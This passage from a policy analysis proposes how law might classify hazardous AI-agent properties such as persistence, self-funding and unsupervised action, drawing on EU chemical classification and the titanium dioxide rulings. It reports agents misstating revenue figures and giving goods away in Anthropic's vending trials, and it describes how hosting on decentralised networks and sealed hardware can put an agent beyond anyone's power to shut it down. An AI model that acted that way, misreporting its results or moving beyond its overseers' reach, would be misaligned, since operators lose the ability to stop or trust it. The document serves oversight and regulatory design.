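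Boddy and Joseph propose taking these measurements inside the model, since a deceptive agent could manipulate its outputs. A probe, a simple statistical model trained on the network's internal activity, would estimate each trait. An operator could then use a slider from −1 to 1 to shift that activity in the direction associated with more or less of the trait. They did not test the idea in their paper and say it needs empirical validation.

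There is some evidence that a model's internal activity contains information about its goals. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), probes estimated a model's distance from its goal in simple grid worlds to within about three steps on average. An experiment much closer to the sliders had mixed results. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) trained probes for five traits in a Qwen model and ran 1,800 trials. Turning up autonomy cut the average number of questions to the user per scenario from 1.04 to 0.12 and raised other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. But all five sliders mainly changed whether the model acted or deferred to the user, and the persistence slider had no reliable effect.

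Yap also found that the probe for attitude to risk was as accurate as the one for eagerness to use tools, yet only the tool-use probe could redirect the model's behaviour. An accurate reading therefore doesn't prove that the measured property causes anything, which is a serious problem for the causal test. The study covered one model, and each scenario lasted at most five turns, which is a short time to observe persistence. Even so, the finding makes a legal ceiling based on such readings look premature.

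*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades agents from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. It recommends oversight in proportion to those grades but does not propose a legal trigger. Efficacy combines how much an agent can change its environment with how much that environment matters. An agent with limited powers over physical objects scores 3 for efficacy, as does one with moderate powers that must work through human intermediaries.

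On these scales, a Waymo car scores 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools scores 3 for both. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, also scores 3 for autonomy but only 1 for efficacy, because it can't affect anything beyond the board. As with the two Llama deployments described earlier, new tools can change an agent's scores without changing the model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say researchers still have to work out how to measure the four dimensions consistently, so the grades are closer to informed judgements than to precise measurements.

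### Testing the four properties

None of these proposals singles out earning money or publishing. Persistence, self-funding, publishing and acting unattended can be considered together because they remove, respectively, the off switch, the budget, the editor and the supervisor, which are ordinary checks on an agent. The table gives a verdict on whether each property should carry duties. It also includes goal complexity, which should not.

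| Property | Contributes to harm | Outsider can measure it | Independent of intelligence | Hard to shed on paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | yes | yes, with a stop drill | mostly | yes |
| Self-funding | mainly with persistence | partly | partly | only if the law follows the money |
| Publishing | yes | yes | yes | only if approval means reading |
| Acting unattended | yes | partly | yes | only with a response drill |
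| Goal complexity | probably | yes | no | mostly |

Persistence, meaning that an agent keeps running after an order to stop, turns a small mistake into a continuing one. An inspector can test for it by giving the order and timing how long the last copy takes to shut down. A surprise drill on the live deployment would be better than a laboratory test, given Cohen's warning about agents that recognise tests. A company whose agent is still sending emails an hour later would fail the drill, even if it had a written shutdown procedure.

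Persistence also doesn't require much intelligence, since a crude program that restarts itself can cause problems for years. But some persistence may come from the model itself. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) measured how strongly people and models stuck to a goal when they could switch to another. On its scale, people averaged 3.17, Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.49 and GPT-5 4.55. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of 40 runs, too rarely to calculate a score. All three are strong models, so capability alone is unlikely to explain the differences. Sticking to a goal is different from ignoring an order to stop, so a law would have to test for the latter directly.

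A self-funding agent can keep running after people stop paying for its server, which would stop most software. This is not much of a worry if the agent shuts down on command. Earning money takes some skill, so self-funding partly depends on intelligence, although an agent that is cheap to run needs to earn less. Financial accounts are good evidence of self-funding if an inspector can get them, but the model's developer may not have them. Anthropic, for example, cannot tell whether the financial trades that Claude orders for its customers actually take place. A company could also collect an agent's income in its own account and pay the server bill by standing order, so that on paper the agent earns nothing. The legal test would have to be whether anyone actually decides to keep paying.

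**Publishing** is the easiest of the four properties to measure, because an inspector can look up which accounts an agent can post or send from and whether its messages wait for approval. It requires little intelligence, since a mail-merge program from the 1990s could do it. Approval is harder to define, because an employee who clicks "approve all" on 500 messages has checked none of them. Osogami mentions a legal team that filed a court document citing cases ChatGPT had invented. People approved that filing, so a rule for agents that publish without approval would not have covered it.

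*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) defines full autonomy as making decisions and putting them into effect without human approval. It holds that autonomy makes no difference to regulatory responsibility where the AI only analyses and presents information. This distinction is sensible, although lawyers' hypothetical cases illustrate how advice can also do damage.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use its models, provides the best evidence that autonomy can vary independently of intelligence. In its programming tool, Claude Code, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases. New users let the tool run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with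 750 sessions of experience. Much of the change seems to have come from people giving the tool more freedom.

Those experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A law that counted only approvals would treat some attentive supervisors as absent, so the definition needs to include the ability to intervene in time. Outsiders will find this ability hard to verify from the model provider's data. Anthropic, for example, cannot reliably group its business customers' requests into sessions or see whether someone reviews the results later. To catch companies that name a supervisor who isn't watching, an inspector would have to visit the operator, trigger an alarm and see whether that person responds before the action takes effect.

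Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade **goal complexity** by how well an agent can break a goal into parts and balance them against each other. One measure they suggest is how long a person would need for the tasks the agent can complete. An outsider can test this, and an agent that can carry out a complicated plan can probably do more damage. But developers try to improve this ability with each new model. The Anthropic study cites an estimate from the research organisation METR that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. A legal cut-off at five hours would soon cover almost every new model, including those that only run with someone watching.

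### How a bad choice comes to light

Even a property that passes all four tests is a proxy for what lawmakers care about. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the legal research institute LawAI, uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases where a legal rule relies on a proxy that fails to serve the rule's purpose. The rule may be overinclusive, covering things it was not meant to cover, or underinclusive, missing things it was meant to cover. Some mismatch is acceptable. A speed limit of 55 mph prohibits some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving, but it is far easier to enforce than an instruction to drive safely.

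Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars was overinclusive. It defined an autonomous vehicle as one that used artificial intelligence, sensors and satellite positioning to drive itself "without the active intervention of a human operator". Commentators soon noticed that this included ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal and replace the law. "Acting unattended" is close enough to Nevada's wording to risk the same problem. A spam filter deletes mail without anyone's active intervention, so the scope of a rule based on this property depends largely on how the drafter defines a "consequential" action.

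The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 had the opposite problem. Congress wanted makers of digital recorders to pay royalties, but its definition of a digital musical recording left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court found that the Act didn't cover the player because it copied files from a hard drive. The court acknowledged that any manufacturer could avoid the Act by passing music through a computer first. Passing an agent's income through a company account could similarly avoid a duty that depends on the agent earning income.

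A proxy can also become outdated. In 1991 the United States restricted exports of computers that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. The Clinton administration raised the limit six times between 1994 and 2000, eventually to 85,000 million. By then buyers could link cheap computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, yet the government kept controls based on this measure until 2006. A cut-off for goal complexity would probably become outdated too. Frequent changes to a threshold are good evidence that it measures technical progress.

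The article recommends writing a rule's purpose into its text and regularly reviewing whether the rule still serves it, though it concedes that agencies often treat such reviews as a formality. A purpose clause would be particularly useful in a rule on self-funding. If the stated purpose were to ensure that people can end an agent's operation by no longer paying for it, a court would have grounds to disregard the standing order.

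### Useful properties and the role of capability

Companies buy agents because they work unattended, send their own messages and keep going when something fails. Osogami concedes that usefulness and risk often increase together. A critic could go further and argue that these properties are harmless until the agent is capable enough to do damage, so a law based on them would mostly burden harmless products.

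The Anthropic study supports this objection. Anthropic had Claude score 998,481 individual actions, such as running code or sending a message, from 1 to 10 for both risk and autonomy, then averaged the scores for similar actions. Automated checks on whether a computer system was healthy averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Sending meeting reminders averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk. Moving containers of reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 2.9 for autonomy but 4.8 for risk. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a recent incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face as a case of capability and loss of control multiplying risk. If the two do multiply, an agent with almost no capability poses almost no risk, however little anyone supervises it.

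A property's usefulness alone is a poor reason not to classify it as hazardous. Petrol is useful because it burns, and the law still requires a flame symbol on the can. Because the two risk factors multiply, reducing either one reduces the risk. An operator can quickly withdraw an agent's payment card or add a supervisor, but can't easily make a model less capable without making it worse at its job. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that an agent's risks are not fully determined when its developer trains it or puts it on the market, which is when a capability trigger would normally apply. Tech Policy Press' *Why Context Not Compute Is the Key to AI Governance* argues that serious harm doesn't always require a frontier model, since low-compute systems can cause it in sensitive settings.

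Anthropic's low risk scores are also less reassuring than they look, because Claude rated each action separately and Anthropic could not reconstruct how its business customers' agents combined them. The scores could therefore miss the risk Osogami raises, that a long sequence of harmless actions can end badly.

This reply is enough to justify light duties, such as naming a principal or proving that the off switch works. A company that sends meeting reminders can manage both. It does not justify heavy duties based on one property, because the reminder service would then face the same burden as an agent that trades unsupervised with its own money. Chemical law avoids this problem by not classing a persistent substance as PBT or vPvB unless it also accumulates in living things. Heavier duties could similarly apply only to agents that have two of the properties, or one property plus a high score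 for something like Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy.

Duties based on hazardous properties, such as acting without supervision, can entirely miss a capable model that helps a malicious person. Someone who asks a chatbot how to make a pathogen and copies the answer into a notebook is supervising every step. The chatbot may also stop on command, earn no money and publish nothing, so only a rule about capability, or about the person, would apply.

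## Deciding what is classified: the model, the agent or the deployment

A drafter who has chosen persistence or self-funding as a hazardous property must still specify whether it belongs to the model, the agent built on it, or a particular deployment of that agent. European regulators faced a similar question about a white pigment. The dispute lasted nine years, and the courts never fully answered the question.

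### Titanium dioxide and overloaded lungs

Titanium dioxide whitens paint, paper, toys and cosmetics. In May 2016 the French health and safety agency, ANSES, proposed that the EU classify it as a category 1B carcinogen by inhalation, the category for substances that regulators presume to cause cancer in humans. The proposal covered particles of every size and shape. In September 2017 the Risk Assessment Committee (RAC), the European Chemicals Agency's expert panel, agreed by consensus on category 2 instead, which is for suspected carcinogens.

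The Commission's regulation, dated October 2019 and published the following February, covered titanium dioxide only as a powder in which at least 1% of the particles had an aerodynamic diameter of 10 micrometres or less. Much larger particles rarely get deep into the lungs. The regulation did not cover the same compound in wet paint. The Commission attached a note, quoted in the General Court of the European Union's *CWS Powder Coatings GmbH v European Commission* (2022), explaining that the hazard arises when people inhale so much dust that their lungs can no longer clear it properly. According to the note, this described the hazard and was not one of the classification criteria.

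Cells in the lungs normally help clear dust by swallowing the particles. Rats that breathe in enough fine titanium dioxide reach "lung overload", where these cells can't keep up. Chronic inflammation follows, and then sometimes tumours. Scientists still disagree about whether this matters for people, according to RIVM (2025), the Dutch public health institute. The RAC thought it could happen in humans, while others argue that rat lungs respond differently and that people are unlikely to inhale enough.

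The classification relied heavily on one rat experiment, the Heinrich study. Some overload of the rats' lungs was expected, but if it was excessive, the tumours would be weak evidence that titanium dioxide causes cancer. The RAC therefore calculated the volume of the particles in the lungs by dividing their mass by their density. It used the density of single particles, but very small particles of titanium dioxide tend to clump, and the clumps are less dense, so the same mass takes up more room. To use made-up numbers, 4 milligrams of dust fills 1 cubic millimetre at a density of 4 milligrams per cubic millimetre, but 2 cubic millimetres if clumping halves the density. The RAC might have judged the overload acceptable only because it had underestimated it.

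### What the courts decided

Manufacturers, importers and users of the pigment sued, and in November 2022 the General Court annulled the classification on two separate grounds. One was that the RAC had made a manifest error in assessing the evidence when it left clumping out of its calculation, and that the Commission had repeated the error by relying on the RAC's opinion.

The other ground concerned which hazards the law lets regulators classify. CLP requires a carcinogen to have the "intrinsic property" to cause cancer, but it doesn't define the term. The General Court read it literally, as "properties which a substance has in and of itself" (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court annuls the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019*, 2022). Titanium dioxide did not meet this definition because the hazard depended on the particles' form, size and quantity, and appeared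 only when the lungs were overloaded. The RAC had itself called the toxicity "non-intrinsic in a classical sense".

The point about quantity is weak, because nearly every poison needs a sufficient dose and hazard classification deliberately doesn't consider how much of a substance anyone will encounter. The better argument is that titanium dioxide may not be special. In its responses to comments on the proposal, the ECHA committee acknowledged that the same pattern might apply to other particles that dissolve poorly and have low toxicity. If so, the hazard belongs to fine, insoluble dust in general, and the label covers only one kind.

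France and the Commission appealed. In February 2025 Advocate General Ćapeta advised the Court of Justice to overturn the judgment. *Titanium Dioxide* (Kila, 2025) reports that Ćapeta wanted to read "intrinsic properties" broadly enough to include hazards that come from a substance's form, physical state or use. Otherwise, the law would fail to protect people from some harmful effects just because they arise under particular conditions.

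The Court of Justice dismissed the appeals on 1 August 2025, but on narrower grounds than the General Court's. It held that the General Court had gone too far in deciding for itself which density was appropriate, since that was a scientific judgement. It still upheld the annulment because the RAC's opinion did not show that it had properly considered how clumping would affect the calculation. The final ruling therefore rests on the evidence ground. *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification of titanium* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) states in a footnote that the judges did not need to examine the arguments about intrinsic properties, because the General Court had added that ground only for completeness.

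A notice in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) confirmed in December that the classification no longer applied. RIVM still supports classifying the powder as a precaution, and would have liked the court to examine what "intrinsic property" means. The higher court neither endorsed nor rejected the General Court's literal reading, which still stands.

The case therefore doesn't finally settle whether EU law can classify a hazard that depends on form or surroundings. But copying the word "intrinsic" into a statute on agents without defining it would be reckless, because an operator's lawyers would soon argue that the agent is harmless in itself and that any danger comes from the server.

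### Where an agent's persistence comes from

Suppose a plumbing company uses an agent to chase unpaid invoices. The agent runs on an ordinary cloud account, and either the office manager or the cloud provider can switch it off. Then somebody moves it to a network of strangers' computers, seals its passwords where no person can read them and gives it a prepaid wallet. The model and its instructions haven't changed, but there may now be nobody who can stop the agent.

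In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong (2026) argue that agents inherit resistance to shutdown from the infrastructure they run on. They call an agent "sovereign" if no single party can end its operation, and "autonomous" to the extent that it works without continuous direction. A highly autonomous agent on a commercial cloud service can still be easy to shut down, while a simple program that follows rigid rules can be almost impossible to shut down, depending on where it runs.

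The infrastructure has several layers. Cables and internet protocols carry the traffic and can route it around a break. A blockchain, a shared record maintained by thousands of computers, runs programs that no single party can alter. A decentralised hardware network pays strangers for the use of their machines. Each machine has a "trusted execution environment", a sealed part of the chip whose contents the owner can neither read nor change. The agent runs there, and the cryptographic keys to its money are kept there too. Hu and Rong use "infrastructural hardness" to mean how hard all this is to stop. It depends on factors such as how many independent machines run the agent, who holds the keys and whether anyone can change the code after launch.

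They describe Spore.fun, a platform where agents issue their own digital tokens and can create new agents, as close to the hard end of the scale. Once an agent is running there, even its developers cannot terminate it or access its keys. Truth Terminal, an agent that began as performance art and obtained $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen, was softer because it depended on a Twitter/X account that the company could suspend. Suspension would have silenced it but left its money untouched. An agent can therefore be hard to stop in one respect and easy in another, so a single score for the whole agent would hide a difference that an inspector needs to know about.

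Hu and Rong's paper is conceptual, and its cases describe how the systems are built rather than what happened when someone tried to shut one down. It may also make these agents sound sturdier than they are. Hu and Rong say that an agent remains vulnerable to failure at every layer and depends on token markets for funding and hardware providers for computing power. An agent that runs out of money loses its hosting. Even so, the central claim is convincing, because moving a program to a different host clearly changes who can stop it.

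Some persistence may still come from the model, since some models keep pursuing a goal longer than others. A regulator could separate the model's influence from the host's by running two models on the same host, then one model on two hosts, and giving a stop order each time. If the result changes mainly with the host, classifying the model would miss the cause. It would also repeat the problem with titanium dioxide, because the label would name one model when other models would be about as hard to stop on the same host.

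Hu and Rong call sovereignty a "relational" property, meaning that it describes the agent's position within its infrastructure and is not intrinsic to the agent. Whether this rules out a classification depends on what is being classified. Persistence may not be intrinsic to the model, but it is intrinsic to a deployment if the statute defines a deployment as including the host, wallet and permissions. The Commission did some of this for titanium dioxide by including powder form and particle size in the classification entry. It couldn't include lung overload, the other part of the mechanism, because that is a condition of the person who inhales the dust. An agent's host and wallet are easier to include because somebody chooses them before launch.

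### The limits of regulating artefacts

The AI Act instead attaches its duties mainly to models and AI systems, much as product law attaches duties to a toy or a lift. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that this approach relies on the unstated assumptions that officials can tell where a system begins and ends when someone deploys it, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that the people involved have clearly separate roles.

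The plumbing company's agent breaks all three. In March the office manager connects it to the company's bank, which changes its risks that afternoon and adds something to the system that the vendor never tested. The model's developer doesn't know about the bank, the vendor may not know where the agent runs, and the office manager probably knows little about the model. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that agents worsen these information gaps, and that duties based on providers' disclosures do not solve the problem of divided responsibility.

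Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but most of the Act's duties for systems apply only to those it classifies as high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws or a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. An agent that chases a plumber's invoices probably falls outside these categories, whether it runs on an office computer or on a network that nobody can shut down. The Act's separate rules for the most powerful models concern the model's capabilities and don't cover where an agent runs either. In June, lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

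Anthropic's experiments with a vending machine illustrate how much the setting can matter. The company had Claude run a machine in Anthropic's office, where it chose stock, set prices and tried to make a profit. The first attempt lost money, partly because Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked. A later version, with improved models and a second agent as "CEO", did much better in the office, but at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

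This is good evidence that a test in one office may not predict behaviour in another, but it doesn't follow that the classification should include everything about the newspaper's office. The system could presumably have been talked into giving away a games console in either place, but different people were talking to it. In chemical terms, the machine's power to buy stock and set prices is part of the hazard, while contact with the journalists is exposure. A workable definition would include what the operator sets up, such as the spending limit, and leave out the people the agent happens to meet.

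### How chemical law classifies mixtures

An agent is assembled from parts, so the rules for chemical mixtures look more promising than those for single substances. For acute toxicity, CLP requires suppliers to use test data on the whole mixture if good data exist. If not, they may be able to use data on similar mixtures, under the bridging principles. If that isn't possible either, they calculate the mixture's toxicity from its ingredients.

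The calculation uses each ingredient's acute toxicity estimate (ATE), which is roughly the dose, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, that kills half the test animals. A lower figure means a stronger poison. The formula is:

100 ÷ ATE of the mixture = the sum of (percentage of each ingredient ÷ its ATE)

For example, a cleaning liquid might be 10% ingredient A, with an oral ATE of 100, and 30% ingredient B, with an oral ATE of 1,000. The rest is water, which the formula ignores. Ingredient A contributes 10 ÷ 100 = 0.1, and ingredient B contributes 30 ÷ 1,000 = 0.03. The total is 0.13, so the mixture's ATE is 100 ÷ 0.13, or about 769. That puts the liquid in category 4 for swallowing, which covers ATEs above 300 and up to 2,000. Ingredient A alone would be in the more severe category 3, but the water dilutes it.

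The rule is different for carcinogens. The supplier normally has to classify a mixture by its ingredients, and a test on the mixture counts only if it reveals an effect that the ingredient data missed, so a clean result can't remove the classification. This is sensible because a test on a few dozen animals can easily miss a rare cancer from a diluted ingredient. A short trial can just as easily miss an agent's rare failures, so drafters might copy this rule and let a trial of the whole agent add a classification, but not cancel one based on a part known to be dangerous.

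### Why adding up an agent's parts fails

The formula works because each ingredient adds to the mixture's toxicity independently of the others. An agent's parts don't contribute independently. Suppose a model translates documents well but has no way to receive money, and a payment account can receive money and pay bills but provides nothing to sell. Neither can fund itself. If someone connects them and adds a listing on a freelance website, the resulting agent might earn $60 a month from translations and pay $50 for its server. The model and the account each score zero for self-funding, so adding their scores gives zero, even though the agent covers its own costs.

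Percentage thresholds are also hard to apply to agents, because a component such as a payment card isn't a measurable percentage of an agent. CLP puts a mixture in the same class as a very persistent and very bioaccumulative substance if it contains at least 0.1% of that substance, because mixing a long-lived molecule with others doesn't make it break down. Mixing also doesn't normally make short-lived molecules last for years, but a model that anyone can delete can become very hard to remove once it has enough money and a host that won't take it down.

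Chemicals can also be hazardous in combination. Bleach gives off chlorine gas when mixed with an acidic toilet cleaner. CLP requires suppliers to take account of reliable evidence that ingredients strengthen one another's effects, and products for the public with more than 1% active chlorine must carry a warning not to use them with other products. Model developers could supply similar warnings, for example against connecting a particular model to a bank account without a spending limit. But they couldn't cover every combination. Ten optional tools allow 1,024 different agents from one model, even before counting the choice of host, so it is more practical to test the combination that someone intends to run.

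Bridging applies to agents better than addition does. Under one of CLP's bridging principles, if tests put two mixtures with the same hazardous ingredients in the same category, the supplier can also put a third mixture there if it has those ingredients at concentrations in between. Suppose tests put a purchasing agent in the same category whether its daily spending limit is $100 or $10,000. A regulator could reasonably accept that category for a limit of $1,000, provided the model, tools, host and supervision were the same. The method suits settings that vary by amount. It would be unsafe when someone adds a new tool, because that tool may do something the old ones could not, however much the agent used them.

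### Comparing the three units

| Unit | Who can measure it | Who would bear the duty | When classification would occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | the developer, or outside testers with access | the developer | before release |
| Agent | the company that assembles it, or a tester with a working copy | the company that builds or sells it | before sale, and after a change to its tools or permissions |
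| Deployment | the operator, or an inspector with access to the host and accounts | the principal | before launch, and after a change to the host, permissions, budget or supervision |

Classifying the model takes the least work, because there are relatively few developers, they have the expertise, and one classification could serve millions of users. The model is the right unit for a hazard that is present wherever the model is used, such as knowledge of how to make a pathogen. For the four properties considered here, however, classifying a model at release is too early. Nobody can say at that point whether it will keep running after a stop order, because that depends partly on a host that someone else will choose later.

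The agent as sold is a better unit for classifying publishing, because the vendor knows how its product sends messages. But the vendor can only guess who will supervise the product or pay for its server. Persistence, self-funding and acting unattended are therefore mainly properties of the deployment.

One objection to classifying deployments is that there are far more of them than models, and the people who run them know much less. A plumbing company that uses an agent, for example, is poorly placed to assess its hazards. Chemical law handles a similar problem by dividing the work. The maker of a hazardous substance sends its customers a safety data sheet, and the company that blends the product uses it to classify the mixture. Similarly, a model developer could supply test results, and the agent's vendor could provisionally classify each standard set-up. The plumbing company would adopt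 the vendor's classification if it kept to one of those set-ups. It would need a new assessment only if it did something unusual, such as moving the agent to a host that the company couldn't switch off.

CLP requires suppliers to consider the forms in which they place a substance on the market and "in which it can reasonably be expected to be used". Under a similar rule for agents, a vendor that advertises an agent as able to run overnight without staff could hardly classify it on the assumption that someone is always watching.

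A harder objection is that a classification of deployments would no longer be about hazard. If the class changes when a supervisor goes off duty, it seems to reflect risk instead. This departs from chemical practice, and drafters should admit this. But an operator, unlike a chemical manufacturer printing a label, knows where its agent will run, what it can spend and who is on duty, so there is less reason to leave those facts out. The people the agent could harm, and how much they stand to lose, would still count as exposure.

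The timing of classification matters most for hosts where an agent is hardest to stop. Hu and Rong point out that regulators might find and punish the person who launched a rogue agent but still be unable to stop it. They also doubt that anyone could require an assessment beforehand, since these networks let people launch programs without permission. That is true of someone determined to break the law, but an ordinary company can still be required to classify a deployment before launch, while an office manager can still decide against the move.

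## Setting criteria for persistence and self-funding

Classifying a deployment before launch requires a measurable test for each property. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical condition for self-funding and one for persistence. The paper warns about a kind of agent that might soon exist and does not propose a legal classification, so both conditions need changes before an inspector could use them.

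Their paper defines a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that can obtain the resources it needs to keep running, and plan and act online without continuing human involvement. Such an agent has four properties. Operational independence means performing tasks without real-time oversight. Resource autonomy means getting and spending enough money or computing credit to run without a fixed sponsor. Persistence, in this paper, means being able to move, copy or restart itself on other infrastructure, so that no single party can easily shut it down. Adaptive capability means changing its behaviour or tools when conditions change.

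An agent can reach these properties in stages, which the paper sets out as four levels.

| Level | What the agent can do | How people can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | use tools and carry out long tasks, on accounts and servers that a sponsor supplies | the sponsor ends the process or revokes its access |
| 2 | hold money, buy services and cover its own costs | whoever controls its host shuts it down, whatever its balance |
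| 3 | start copies elsewhere and continue from them | people remove copies faster than new ones appear |
| 4 | also revise its own strategies, tools and code as conditions change | no single organisation can |

Persistence and self-funding should be separate hazard classes, each with its own criteria. Using these levels as legal categories would be a mistake because each one assumes the level below it. For example, an agent with a prepaid wallet on a network that nobody can shut down may earn nothing. It would fail the test for level 2 but still be harder to stop than most agents that pass.

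### When an agent covers its own costs

Qu and colleagues call an agent self-funding when its expected revenue is at least equal to its running costs:

E[R] ≥ C_op

C_op = C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

R is the agent's total revenue over a chosen period, such as a week. E[R] is the expected value of R, the average of all possible revenues weighted by their probability. C_op is the total operating cost over the same period, the sum of what is spent on running the model (C_inf), outside tools and services (C_tool), servers and storage (C_cloud), cryptocurrency transaction fees (C_tx), and failed attempts (C_retry).

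Two figures in the paper, from different systems, can be combined into an example. One agent reportedly earned about $200 within a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. The developer of another system, MiniMax M2.5, reported running costs of about $1 an hour under certain configurations, or $168 a week. An agent with that revenue and that cost would have $32 left over and count as self-funding. If it also spent $40 on tools and failed attempts, it would lose $8 a week and no longer count.

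The result also depends on prices unrelated to the agent. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article from a Chinese business site, reports that the freelance marketplace Upwork had 90% more contracts for generative AI and creative production in early 2026 than a year before, but that average income per contract fell by 13%. A fall of that size would cut the example agent's revenue to $174 and its surplus to $6, and a fall of more than 16% would remove it from the class. Prices can also rise, since OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found larger budgets for AI-related projects.

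Whether an agent is self-funding depends just as much on its costs. An agent that earns $100 a week is not self-funding if computing costs $1 an hour, or $168 a week. If the price falls to 50 cents an hour, its weekly cost drops to $84 and it becomes self-funding, even though the agent itself hasn't changed. A chemical's half-life, by contrast, doesn't change when the chemical gets cheaper. A regulator could calculate every agent's costs from an official price list, but someone would have to keep the list up to date, and each update would move some agents into or out of the class.

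Using an average has another problem. Suppose an agent earns $1,000 in one week out of five and nothing in the other four. Its expected revenue is $200 a week, so it passes the test at $168. But if it starts with no savings, there is an 80% chance that it can't pay its first week's bill. Conversely, an agent with $10,000 in its wallet and no income fails the test, but can pay $168 a week for more than a year. Qu and colleagues mention reserves as a way to absorb bad weeks, but their inequality doesn't include them.

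A more useful measure for an inspector would be how long the agent can keep paying if people stop giving it money. When costs exceed revenue, that time is:

T = B ÷ (C_op − E[R])

B is the balance the agent can spend. With $10,000, no income and costs of $168 a week, T is about 59 weeks. With $100 of weekly income, it rises to 147 weeks. If revenue covers costs, the agent has no predictable end date. A statute could, for example, classify a deployment as self-funding if T exceeds 90 days and no person has to approve its payments. T still changes with prices, so this doesn't remove the problem, but the principal can control T by keeping the balance low, without predicting the market for blog posts. In the example with no income, a wallet holding $2,000 would last 83 days, which is below the cut-off.

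A definition of self-funding shouldn't treat an empty wallet as proof that an agent is gone. Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, point out that an agent on a blockchain freezes when it can't pay for its next transaction and starts again if anyone tops up its wallet, perhaps decades later. The paper is speculative design, built around an imaginary technical standard dated 2035, but this point concerns infrastructure that already exists.

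### What agents have earned so far

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the vending-machine experiment described earlier, is one of the few long trials of an agent in a real business. The first phase lost money. Anthropic and its partner, Andon Labs, then upgraded the model, let the agent see what it had paid for its stock, and made it research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded from San Francisco to New York and London.

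This is a real improvement, but it falls well short of self-funding. People stacked the shelves and helped the agent out of awkward deals with customers. Anthropic also withheld access to a payment interface, so the agent had to ask a human before buying anything. The text omits the cost of running the models (C_inf in the formula), so a profit on snacks would not show that the agent could fund itself.

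The experiment also shows why an inspector should ask for bank statements rather than rely on an agent's own accounts. In one message, the agent acting as chief executive gave a revenue target of $15,000 and current revenue of $2,649.20, but put the gap at $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80. In another, it announced that the business had gone from nothing to "$527+infinite pipeline across 4 continents".

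Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reported that Andon Labs' experiment had led to AI-run shops and cafes within a year. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the owners of one shop gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna hired staff, made scheduling mistakes and placed large, unnecessary orders. It predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. An agent that starts with that much money could run for a long time without earning anything, if its owners let it spend the money freely.

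An agent that earns money from freelance work done entirely on a computer doesn't need a person to do physical tasks such as stocking a fridge. The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests agents on 240 projects that professionals had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives Anthropic's Fable 5 a score of 15.8%. When Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the index, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Qu and colleagues cite this earlier figure, which is now out of date, as evidence that self-funding is still difficult.

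That page also states how much each model could spend on a project. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* puts the average project value at $632.60. Multiplying this value by a model's success rate gives a rough estimate of its income per attempt, assuming clients pay the human price for acceptable work and nothing for the rest.

| Model | Success rate | Estimated income per attempt | Maximum spending per attempt |
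|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $150 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $53 | $50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $40 | $50 |

If each model spent its whole budget, Opus 4.8 would roughly break even and Fable 5, the strongest of the three, would lose the most. This comparison is rough because the budgets are upper limits, which the Center for AI Safety set high enough that most projects would not reach them. The estimate also assumes that agents succeed equally often on cheap and expensive projects. The median project was worth only $200, so a few large ones account for much of the average. Still, the table suggests that a more capable agent isn't necessarily closer to covering its own costs, because it may also cost more to run.

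The RLI probably understates what a selective agent could earn. Early successes were concentrated in areas such as sound effects, logos and report writing, and an agent looking for money could take only those jobs. Qu and colleagues similarly write that an agent need only be profitable in a narrow field or some of the time. But the index leaves out work that requires dealing with clients directly, and a real freelancer has to find clients and persuade them to pay.

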